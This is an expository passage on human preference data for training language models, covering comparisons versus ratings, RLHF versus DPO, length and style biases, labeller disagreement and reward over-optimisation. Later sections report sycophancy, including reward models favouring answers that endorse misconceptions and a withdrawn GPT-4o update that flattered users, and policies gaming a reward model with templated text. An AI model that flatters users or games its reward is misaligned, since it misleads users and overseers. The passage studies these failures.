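In 2017, Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because they had found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, though they published no figures on this. Their experiment on scores did not test human consistency, because a program that knew the true reward replaced the human judge and the scores contained no human error. In one condition, the program gave the exact total reward for each clip, and the reward model learnt to predict that total by minimising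 the squared error. In the other, the program identified only which of two clips had the higher total.

The exact totals contain more information than comparisons, since they determine every comparison. Yet on the simulated robots, with 700 judgements, comparisons worked much better. Christiano and colleagues thought this was because the size of the rewards varied so much. Suppose three clips have rewards of 1, 2 and 100. A 10% error on the largest adds 100 to the squared error, while mixing up the two small ones adds only 2. Training on the totals will therefore concentrate on the largest reward, even if the agent currently has to choose between behaviours like the other two. In training on comparisons, the choice between the two small rewards counts as much as any other.

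Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem of scale on the Atari games by clipping the rewards, so that the model in effect predicted only their sign. Scores and comparisons still gave significantly different results on these games, but neither was consistently better.

The robot result therefore shows how easily a network learns from each kind of label. It is weak evidence about human ratings of text, because a scale from 1 to 7 has no values as large as 100 and people make errors when they score. The case against human ratings depends more on their inconsistency, which this experiment didn't include.

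### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison doesn't record how much better the chosen response is, or whether either response is any good. If one response dates a 1994 film to 1997 and the other dates it to 2003, the labeller may choose 1997 because it is closer, and the data will then contain a false answer marked as preferred.

With enough comparisons, Thurstone's method can recover the size of a difference if people sometimes disagree. It can't recover the absolute level, because the comparisons depend only on the gaps between scores for the same prompt. A reward model could therefore give 3 to the better of two wrong answers to one question, and 1 to an excellent answer to another. This does little harm in training, because the policy chooses only between responses to the same prompt. But it is a problem for a developer who wants to know whether an answer is good enough to show to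 a user. Ratings are at least meant to measure that, even if the standard drifts.

Christiano expected comparisons to be especially useful early in training, when all the outputs are poor. Ratings would presumably cluster near the bottom of the scale, but a labeller could still say which output was less bad.

Comparisons can also form a cycle. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities. Christiano's Arbital essay suggests treating the comparison as a game in which two players each submit a response and the preferred one wins. The best strategy here is to submit each response a third of the time. He thought such a solution would be acceptable for most purposes, even if the comparisons recorded only wins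 and losses, because no alternative reliably beats the responses it uses.

### Ratings and choices that disagree

Ratings and comparisons of the same text often disagree, although they ought to give similar results. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for responses by Alpaca-7B, a small open model. People rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two responses or called a tie. Bansal and colleagues then worked out which response the ratings favoured in each of 500 pairs.

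| | Choice: tie | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Response 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Response 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and direct choices gave the same result for only 41% of the pairs. Most mismatches were a tie under one method and a winner under the other. Equal ratings were common because about 80% of the responses scored above 4, and many got a perfect 7. In 14% of the pairs, one response was rated higher but the other was chosen in the direct comparison. These were about a third of the pairs that had a winner under both methods.

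The ratings and choices may have come from different people, so these figures don't show that individuals contradict themselves. Even when everyone was making choices, one annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Counted the same way, the ratings and choices in the table match at the same rate. So the inconsistency between the methods could be little more than ordinary disagreement between people.

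The evidence from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, avoids this difficulty because the same model gave both the ratings and the choices. The two matched in only 42% of 42,000 pairs, though they favored opposite responses in just 9%. The procedure also created extra ties, because Bansal and colleagues showed the model each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed.

Bansal and colleagues believe that people pay attention to different qualities when they rate responses than when they compare them, but it isn't clear which qualities matter more in each case. They write in their summary that people rate denser responses higher but favour accuracy when comparing. In one of their examples, however, the people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the denser one down.

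The choice between ratings and comparisons also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its comparisons. For each test prompt, Alpaca generated 64 responses, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. When people compared the results with responses from an older OpenAI model, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time. Selecting with the ratings model raised this to 39.2%, and with the comparison model to 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings model raised the result by 5 points and the comparison model by 4.3.

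Some of the apparent advantage of comparisons may therefore come from evaluating with comparisons too, and some from a larger budget, since the comparisons cost \$600 and the ratings \$150. The first is a fair worry about any study that trains and tests with the same kind of judgement. At least in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study, the models trained on comparisons also did better on ratings.

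### Judging a summary and writing one

The usual argument for comparisons over demonstrations is that people can recognise better work than they can produce. It is easier to notice that a summary of the beach post leaves out the poster's question than to write one that fits the question, the cycling and the nerves into 48 tokens. This advantage is plausible for a short summary of a Reddit post, but it shrinks when answers are hard to check.

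Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to collect both kinds of data from the same people, but some of them later did so on a different task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) set out to summarise whole novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words. (This project, led by Jeff Wu of OpenAI, is separate from the fine-grained feedback study by Wu, Hu and colleagues.) Their model summarises short passages, then summarises the summaries, until one summary covers the book. To save labellers' time, they tested demonstrations against comparisons only on passages from near the start of each book.

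In one experiment, researchers trained three versions of a 6-billion-parameter model by imitation, on about 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 demonstrations. They then trained the first two further with RLHF, using about as many comparisons as demonstrations for each. The model with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as the one trained on 10,000 demonstrations alone. But the model with 10,000 of each was significantly better than the one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

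In these results, one comparison counts the same as one demonstration, but comparisons took only a third as long to collect. Each mixed dataset therefore took about two-thirds as long as the demonstrations it was tested against. Even the 5,000 comparisons that only matched 5,000 extra demonstrations saved time.

Wu and colleagues concluded that comparisons become more efficient once the model has passed a quality threshold. That makes sense, because comparing two poor summaries only identifies the less poor one, while a demonstration shows what a good one looks like. Raghavendra and colleagues' budget study also found comparisons more useful once the model had learnt what kind of response to give.

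This is the fairest test of the two kinds of data so far in this account, but it used only one model size, short passages and a single round of reinforcement learning. No version learnt from comparisons alone, so we can't tell from it how a model would do without demonstrations.

### A reward model adds no information

RLHF has another advantage that is harder to explain. It usually gives better results than DPO and similar methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask how this is possible when both learn from the same human verdicts. In RLHF, the comparisons determine the reward model, and the policy then learns from the reward model. A result called the data processing inequality limits how much can get through:

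$$I(\text{preferences};\text{policy})\le I(\text{preferences};\text{reward model})\le I(\text{preferences};\text{comparisons})$$

Here $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Anything derived from the comparisons alone can't reveal more about people's choices than the comparisons themselves do. The policy's new responses don't add information either, because the reward model that scores them learnt about people's choices only from the original comparisons.

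Swamy and colleagues also proved that, under ideal conditions, RLHF and direct training produce the same policy. Direct training looks for the policy whose log probabilities best predict people's choices when used as scores. RLHF first looks for the reward model $\hat r$ that best predicts the choices. In the simplest version of the proof, which leaves out the starting model, it then looks for the policy that maximises the average score plus the entropy $H(\pi)$, a measure of how varied its responses are. This can be rewritten as

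$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)]+H(\pi)=\log Z-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p),\qquad p(y)=\frac{e^{\hat r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $Z$ makes the probabilities in $p$ add up to 1. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=p$, so $p$ is the best policy.

If the available reward models are exactly the log probabilities of the available policies, the best reward model is $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that direct training would find. Since the probabilities in $\hat\pi$ add up to 1, $Z$ is 1 and $p$ is $\hat\pi$. RLHF therefore produces the same policy as direct training but takes more steps.

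If 88% of people prefer the answer with 1994 to the one with 1997, for example, the reward model learns to score the 1994 answer 2 points higher. If those are the only two answers, the best policy for those scores writes 1994 with probability 0.88. Direct training also produces a gap of 2, this time between the log probabilities, so the probability of 1994 is again 0.88. Swamy and colleagues proved a similar result for DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty, as long as the network can represent the best policy.

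A method called SPIN creates comparisons without a judge, by treating each demonstration as preferred to a response that the policy wrote itself. Swamy and colleagues showed that in a simplified version of SPIN, these comparisons add nothing to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The policy's own responses contribute nothing on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the policy gradient.

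### Why does RLHF still do better?

Swamy and colleagues then compared RLHF with direct training on the Reddit summaries, using the open Pythia models. To keep the two methods as similar as possible, they used DPO for both. In the direct version, they trained the policy on the human comparisons. In the RLHF version, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst.

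GPT-4o judged the summaries and rated the version with the reward model clearly better. The reward model even improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same human comparisons, while a second pass of DPO over those comparisons did not do as well. When Swamy and colleagues used less data, the gap in win rates stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points.

The proof assumed perfect optimisation and matching sets of policies and reward models, so something about real training must break the equivalence. One suggestion is that fresh samples from the policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues reply that those samples contain no new human judgements, and that someone with unlimited computing power could find the best policy for a reward model without sampling at all. This argument is theoretical and doesn't rule out a practical benefit.

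Another possibility is that direct methods are worse at keeping the policy close to its starting model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this probably contributes, but both versions in their experiment used the same penalty. In earlier studies they cite, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap either.

The extra samples might also make a good policy easier to find, just as filling in more numbers makes a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues had the policy summarise additional posts. This nearly tripled the training data for the version with the reward model, but the win rate barely changed.

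Swamy and colleagues also tested whether reward models help because they make better use of varied data than policies do. The original comparisons included summaries from many models, so the team built a narrower dataset from a single model's summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Using a reward model still improved a policy that had already been trained with DPO.

The last of these explanations, that reward models handle unfamiliar responses better, is partly right. When Swamy and colleagues picked the best of many new summaries, ordinary reward models did better than the scores implied by a DPO policy. But the reward models were also better at predicting held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data. Better handling of unfamiliar text can't explain that, so it can't be the root cause. The remaining question is why a network learns more from the same comparisons when it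 produces a score than when it acts as a policy.

### A simple reward and a complicated policy

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is the generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. In one of their examples, a maze, a reward model can judge a route by checking only whether it reaches the goal without going through a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every square.

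Large networks can represent both simple and complex functions, but they seem to need fewer examples to learn simple ones. If the reward is simple, the first stage of RLHF can therefore learn it reasonably well from limited comparisons. The second stage then considers only policies that are best for some simple reward. This set is much smaller than the set of all policies the network could represent, which direct training has to search.

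DPO can't avoid this by treating its policy as a reward model, because the policy's token scores also have to include predictions about the rest of the response. Suppose that people care only about whether the year is right, and that the starting model gets it right 90% of the time after the opening "The film came out in" and 50% of the time after "I think it was". A reward model can ignore the opening and check the year, but the policy has to learn to prefer the first opening. That preference depends on how often the starting model gets the year right after each opening, as well as on what people want.

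This gap concerns what networks can learn from comparisons, whereas the argument for comparisons over demonstrations was about what people can do. People might find a task easy to judge, but for reasons that are very hard for a network to learn.

There is some evidence that judging summaries of Reddit posts is fairly simple for a network. Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary almost as well as one of equal size, and that a much larger one did no better. Developers sometimes rely on this, as OpenAI did when it used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy.

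### Two tasks without the gap

If the generation–verification gap explains the advantage of RLHF, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks. In one, the summaries were two words long, so writing them took almost no planning. GPT-4o provided the comparisons and judged the results. Training with the reward model improved the DPO policy's win rate by at most about one percentage point.

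In the other experiment, they kept the normal length but defined a good summary by its ROUGE-L score, which measures how many of its words appear in the same order in the human-written summary of that post. To judge perfectly by this standard, a reward model would need the human summary of every post, and a policy with those summaries could copy them out. This time the reward model brought no improvement, although a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

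Both results fit the prediction, but they also have other explanations. Two-word summaries leave less room for errors to build up or for the policy to drift into unfamiliar text. And a reward model can't estimate ROUGE-L well without the human summary of a new post, so training on its scores would probably work poorly whatever the reason for RLHF's usual advantage. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against the others.

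They also predict that the advantage should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the right policy in every situation. They saw no sign of this with the amounts of data they had, and they take this to mean that the available dataset is still far too small.

### Can a policy judge answers it can't write?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also starts from the observation that scores implied by a policy tend to be less accurate on new data than those from an ordinary reward model. It challenges one version of the explanation by proving that such a policy can recognise correct answers without first learning to write them.

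Suppose the policy's implied score, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}})$, has to be higher for every correct answer than for every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$. The policy can do this by making each correct answer about $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the starting model, without making any incorrect answer more likely. If $\delta$ is twice $\beta$, that factor is about 7.4, so a correct answer that began with a probability of one in a billion can stay below one in a hundred million. The policy would almost never generate that answer, even though its implied score ranks the answer above every incorrect one.

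Razin and colleagues also ran experiments on Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such a route is easy to check but can be extremely hard to find. They conclude that having to learn to generate answers doesn't explain why implied scores are less accurate.

The theorem shows that a policy can judge well without writing well, which is a strong objection to the idea that judging with a policy requires the ability to write. It is a weaker objection to Swamy and colleagues' argument about limited data, because it doesn't show that DPO will find such a policy from a few thousand comparisons.

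Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, support Swamy and colleagues but add conditions. They first consider the case where comparisons are unlimited but one of the models cannot represent what it should learn.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network can represent the best policy | RLHF and DPO do equally well | DPO does at least as well |
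| Policy network can't | RLHF does at least as well | Either can do better |

When only the policy is too limited, RLHF can still learn the true reward and then find the best policy available. DPO may still do worse than RLHF, even with fresh comparisons of the policy's own responses. When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF passes the reward model's mistakes on to the policy, while DPO avoids them.

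Shi and colleagues then showed that DPO can need more data even when neither model is too limited. In their example, the model writes two tokens. The reward for the first depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features that describe it. Ignoring constants and minor terms, the error in the learned reward after $n$ comparisons is

$$\text{reward model: at most }\frac{k\log d}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: at least }\frac{d}{n}$$

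Having few relevant features helps the reward model but not DPO, because DPO's score for the first token also has to predict what will follow, which can depend on all the features. Earlier work found that a reward model can work well with about 4% to 8% of its features. With 1,000 features, 50 of which matter, the formulas put the reward model's error at about a third of DPO's.

The proof doesn't show that a practical reward model would beat DPO, because its bound for the reward model requires a method that is hard to compute. A more practical method has an error of at most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The bound for DPO also holds only when $n$ is at least roughly $d^2$. With a million comparisons in the same example, the practical method's error is at most about 0.019, while DPO's is at least about 0.001.

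Their experiments give some support to this. Using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Shi and colleagues trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of answers for safety and overall quality. As the data became scarcer, the reward models learnt the preferences better than the DPO policies did. In separate tests with another model standing in for human judgement, RLHF did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they instead froze most of the reward model.

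## Does a verdict on the whole response capture overall quality?

Some qualities belong to a whole response rather than to any of its words. Suppose a user asks for a short message to their manager, Sam. The user's grandmother has died, so they will miss Thursday's shift and return on Friday. One response reads "Hi Sam, I'm afraid my grandmother has died, so I won't be able to work on Thursday. I'll be back on Friday." The other reads "Hi Sam, I hope you're having a fantastic week! I won't be able to work on Thursday. I'll be back on Friday. My grandmother has died."

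Each sentence of the second message is acceptable, and the message contains the same facts as the first, but nobody should send it. The fault lies in the tone and the order, so a labeller who had to mark the bad sentence would struggle. The greeting would suit a message about a dentist's appointment, and the last sentence is needed somewhere in the message. If the message left out the reason for the absence, it would be incomplete, though every remaining sentence would be fine. If it added "I can come in on Thursday if you need me", it would contradict itself, and either of the two conflicting sentences could be the wrong one.

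A labeller also has to balance these qualities. Stiennon and colleagues asked their labellers to consider six things in a summary: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Those near the top of the list counted for more, but labellers had no fixed rules for trading one against another. One summary that only repeated the post's title, "Screwed up with boss... what should I do?", scored 7 out of 7 for both accuracy and coherence, and 3 for coverage. Its overall score was 2 because it left out almost everything a reader would need.

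### Small edits that change the meaning

A reward model learns only from the choices, so it might learn something much cruder than quality. To check, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other people preferred the edited version to the original 84.1% of the time, and the reward model with 6.7 billion parameters gave it the higher score 82.8% of the time. One edit changed a single word, turning "She doesn't like me and I don't like her" into "She doesn't like me and I still like her". This raised the score by 0.64, which means a 65% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry model.

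The researchers also swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that whoever did something became the person it happened to. The reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. In another test, they shuffled the first three sentences of a post. The model scored the original order higher 75.5% of the time, even though both versions contained the same sentences. This kind of fault spoils the second message to Sam.

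ROUGE, an automatic measure that counts shared words, would miss most of this, because swapping two people's roles barely changes the words. On pairs of summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. On the harder pairs from the human-feedback model, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level, while the reward model's stayed above chance.

ROUGE was also a worse target to optimize than the reward models. Stiennon and colleagues generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one that scored highest, either on ROUGE or on a reward model. As the number of candidates grew, the quality of the summaries picked by ROUGE peaked earlier and at a much lower level.

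The reward model also worked on news articles, which were not in its training data. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs, nearly as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). So verdicts on whole summaries contain a good deal of information about meaning, and a network can extract it.

### Length and formatting

The same tests showed a bias towards longer summaries. When an improving edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time (an appendix to the paper gives 76.2% and 66.0%). When the edit made the summary longer, the figures were 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the reward model. People favoured improvements less often when the edit shortened the text, and this difference was larger for the reward model.

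The reward model had learned other shortcuts too. Many of the Reddit posts ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with a question. Stiennon and colleagues added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from r/tifu, a part of Reddit for embarrassing stories, where the question makes no sense. The smaller reward model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored the summary without the question higher only 34.3% of the time, while the larger one did so 74.5% of the time. The larger model did worse on another test, which compared a post's title with the same title written twice. It scored the single title higher 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

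Public rankings of language models have a similar problem. On Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site's operators fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes to rank the models. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang from the Arena team added style to the formula. For length alone, the idea is

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(s_A-s_B+\gamma\,\frac{\ell_A-\ell_B}{\ell_A+\ell_B}\Big)$$

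where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' strengths, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers, and $\gamma$ is the advantage that voters give to length. The full version also counted headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini, a small model that had ranked surprisingly high, dropped several places, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

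An adjustment like this can overcorrect. A longer answer sometimes wins because it has useful content that the shorter one lacks, and the formula treats part of that advantage as an effect of style.

Style affects judgements of fiction as well. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories written by language models. They tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences. Of the surface features the researchers measured, the difference in average sentence length had the strongest correlation with the students' preferences (−0.59). In fiction, though, sentence length may be part of what makes a story good.

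### Confident mistakes

Overall judgements seem to give too little weight to factual accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought was important. Another group checked the texts for ten types of error, and a regression estimated how much each type lowered the overall rating.

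Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source also lowered it, but by much less. Four types of error, including harmful content, had no effect, but they were so rare in these texts that we can infer little about how people would treat them.

A rating in the summarisation study shows the same tolerance. A Reddit user's summary of their own post got 6 out of 7 overall, even though it got only 4 for accuracy. Under the instructions, a 4 meant that the summary contained at least one substantial claim that the post didn't support.

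People may fail to notice the errors. Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either cautiously or with authority, but didn't show this instruction to the crowdworkers who judged the answers. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers. Crowdworkers had missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the text sounded confident. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter, yet the crowdworkers reported more errors in them.

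A reward model trained on such judgements would penalise false claims too lightly if labellers often missed them. Suppose a labeller who notices a false claim lowers the response's score by 2 points, but labellers notice only one in four such claims. The average penalty is then roughly half a point, about the same as for a clumsy sentence. If confident wording makes labellers notice fewer errors, the reward model will also learn to favour confident wording.

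There is some evidence that this happens. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, although better answers may also sound more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. But that is one model, and it differs from the others in many ways besides RLHF.

Asking about each quality separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who have decided that an answer is bad seem to find other faults in it. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly called it irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

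### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its causes in the public HH-RLHF comparisons. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

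Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response was preferred, but the effect was modest. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred.

A verdict on the whole response can conflict with its overall quality. Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was deliberately harsh, because the researchers had used a similar reward model to select each agreeing answer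 from 4,096 attempts.

Optimizing against that reward model had mixed effects. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning stage, the model became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model reduced some forms of sycophancy. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons can't be the only cause.

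Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable response in three sets of human comparisons.

| Dataset | Preferred the more agreeable | Both equally agreeable | Preferred the less agreeable |
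|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference is fairly weak in the first two datasets and almost absent in the third, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, and they argue that this weakens the simple account that annotators teach models to flatter. When a user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, however, the more agreeable response had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, the largest in their main breakdown, and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

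Even a weak preference can have a large effect after training. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.35. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the pre-training odds of giving the more agreeable response rather than the other by about 35. This assumes that agreeableness alone caused the gap and that training reaches the optimum, so real effects should be smaller, as the mixed results for Claude 2 suggest.

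In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its tests with users had looked good before the release, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. A thumbs-up rates one response instead of comparing two, but it is still a single verdict on the whole response, and it can reward an answer that pleases the user at the time but serves them badly later.

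### Carelessness or taste?

Biases are errors that many people share, but people also disagree with each other. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. Their agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the best labellers on the easiest. When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the disagreement must have come from details that one person had missed, unless the researchers persuaded each other without pointing out anything new.

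If a share $p$ of people prefer one response, two people chosen at random will agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

We would see an agreement rate of 72% if every pair split people 83 to 17. The rate for two summaries from the human-feedback model is 60%, which we would see if every pair split people 72 to 28.

Recent figures for matters of taste are lower. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that people agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. The seven students who compared short stories had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But people agree more on some questions about stories. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports 91.6% agreement between people who labelled stories, with higher agreement on quality than on features such as genre and tone.

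Low agreement could mean that people were careless or that they wanted different things. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe carelessness with a simple formula. If a share $p$ of attentive people would choose response A, a particular user chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness. A user with $\eta=1$ judges carefully, and one with $\eta=0$ tosses a coin. Suppose that A wins 60% of the votes. That could happen because everyone is attentive and 60% of them prefer A. It could also happen because everyone would prefer A if they paid attention, but $\eta$ is only 0.2. The votes alone can't tell these apart.

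Each person's choices help show whether the students were clicking at random or disagreeing. Random clicking would pull everyone towards 50%, but one student chose the story from the newer "reasoning" model in 48 of 60 pairs (80%), which would almost never happen by chance. Another chose it in only 37% of pairs. The researchers also checked how long people took and whether removing any one person changed the results, and concluded that the students were weighing the qualities of a story differently. The verdicts of an automated judge built from language models did not reflect this disagreement. The judge chose the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while people chose it in 55.2%.

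Another clue to the cause of disagreement is whether it is concentrated on particular texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with people who sorted texts into categories. In the more reliable of the studies it covers, a model's agreement with a person averaged 0.89 on texts that other people found clear, and 0.66 on texts that divided them. The language models also disagreed more with each other on the texts that divided people, which human tiredness or haste can't explain. The texts, or the instructions for sorting them, were probably ambiguous.

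People sometimes have no real preference between two responses. In a small test in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called the two answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. If they had been forced to choose and had picked at random for those pairs, they would have agreed with each other only 80% of the time, even with perfect agreement on the rest. In pilot studies for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026), people could say whether a reply was reasonable but struggled to rank two reasonable replies, so the researchers replaced comparisons with a yes-or-no question about each reply.

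Developers should handle careless labelling differently from differences in taste. They can reduce careless errors by collecting more votes or dropping careless labellers. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer from three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But if labellers disagree because their tastes differ, taking the most common answer discards the minority's preferences.

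Cai and Li propose to find careless users by showing them answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often, so the developer can discard the votes of those who don't. But this test can't distinguish someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style from someone who isn't paying attention. Discarding data can also be wasteful. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out labellers with poor agreement didn't help their reward model, and that low-confidence labels were still better than none.

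### Pushing the score too far

A reward model can correctly judge nearly all the responses it is given and still be a bad target to optimize. To measure this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using a different KL penalty for each. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with ones written by Reddit users. The paper plots how often labellers preferred the policies' summaries, and how often the reward model predicted they would, against each policy's distance from the supervised model.

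At first, people's preference for the summaries and the reward model's score both rise. With over-optimisation, people's preference levels off and then falls while the score keeps rising, so that eventually a higher score means a worse summary.

The strength of the penalty largely determines how far a policy moves along the curve. One policy trained against this reward model with $\beta$ at 0.10 reached a KL divergence of 3.8 from the supervised model, and another with $\beta$ at 0.05 reached 19. The most extreme policy reached about 250. Averaged over a 48-token summary, a divergence of 250 means the policy made its typical token choice about 180 times as likely as the supervised model did. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.3 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy, which had a divergence of 14.

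The extreme policy, which wrote the garbled gymnastics summary, uses the same template for almost all its summaries. The template describes somebody "stubbornly" doing something, includes a complaint about "negatively effecting" progress, and ends with a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still give the rough gist of each post. The pleas may have the same origin as the "What should I do?" bias, since a reward model that gives higher scores to requests for advice will also give them to misspelt requests, unless it has learned not to.

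A small calculation shows why ordinary tests don't give much warning. Suppose that one summary in 10,000 from the supervised model contains some odd phrase, and the reward model wrongly gives such summaries 5 extra points. All the other summaries score the same. Under the best policy, the share of summaries with the odd phrase is then

$$\frac{0.0001\,e^{5/\beta}}{0.0001\,e^{5/\beta}+0.9999}$$

This is 1.5% with $\beta$ at 1 and 69% with $\beta$ at 0.5. Yet only about two in every 10,000 test comparisons would contain the phrase, so the reward model's measured accuracy would hardly change.

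Over-optimisation also happens with rewards that aren't learned, as the experiment with ROUGE showed. With a learned reward, it can happen even when the original human verdicts are right. No labeller said that "pls halp" makes a good summary. The reward model's scores were unreliable for text unlike any it was trained on, and training pushed the summariser towards text that it scored too high.

Developers can correct such guesses by showing people the policy's new output. In the summarisation study, the final reward models learned from more than 8,000 extra comparisons between summaries from two policies trained against the earlier reward model. This works when people can see what is wrong. If the policy has learned to sound confident while getting facts wrong, more comparisons from the same labellers may reinforce this behaviour.

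### One number for several qualities

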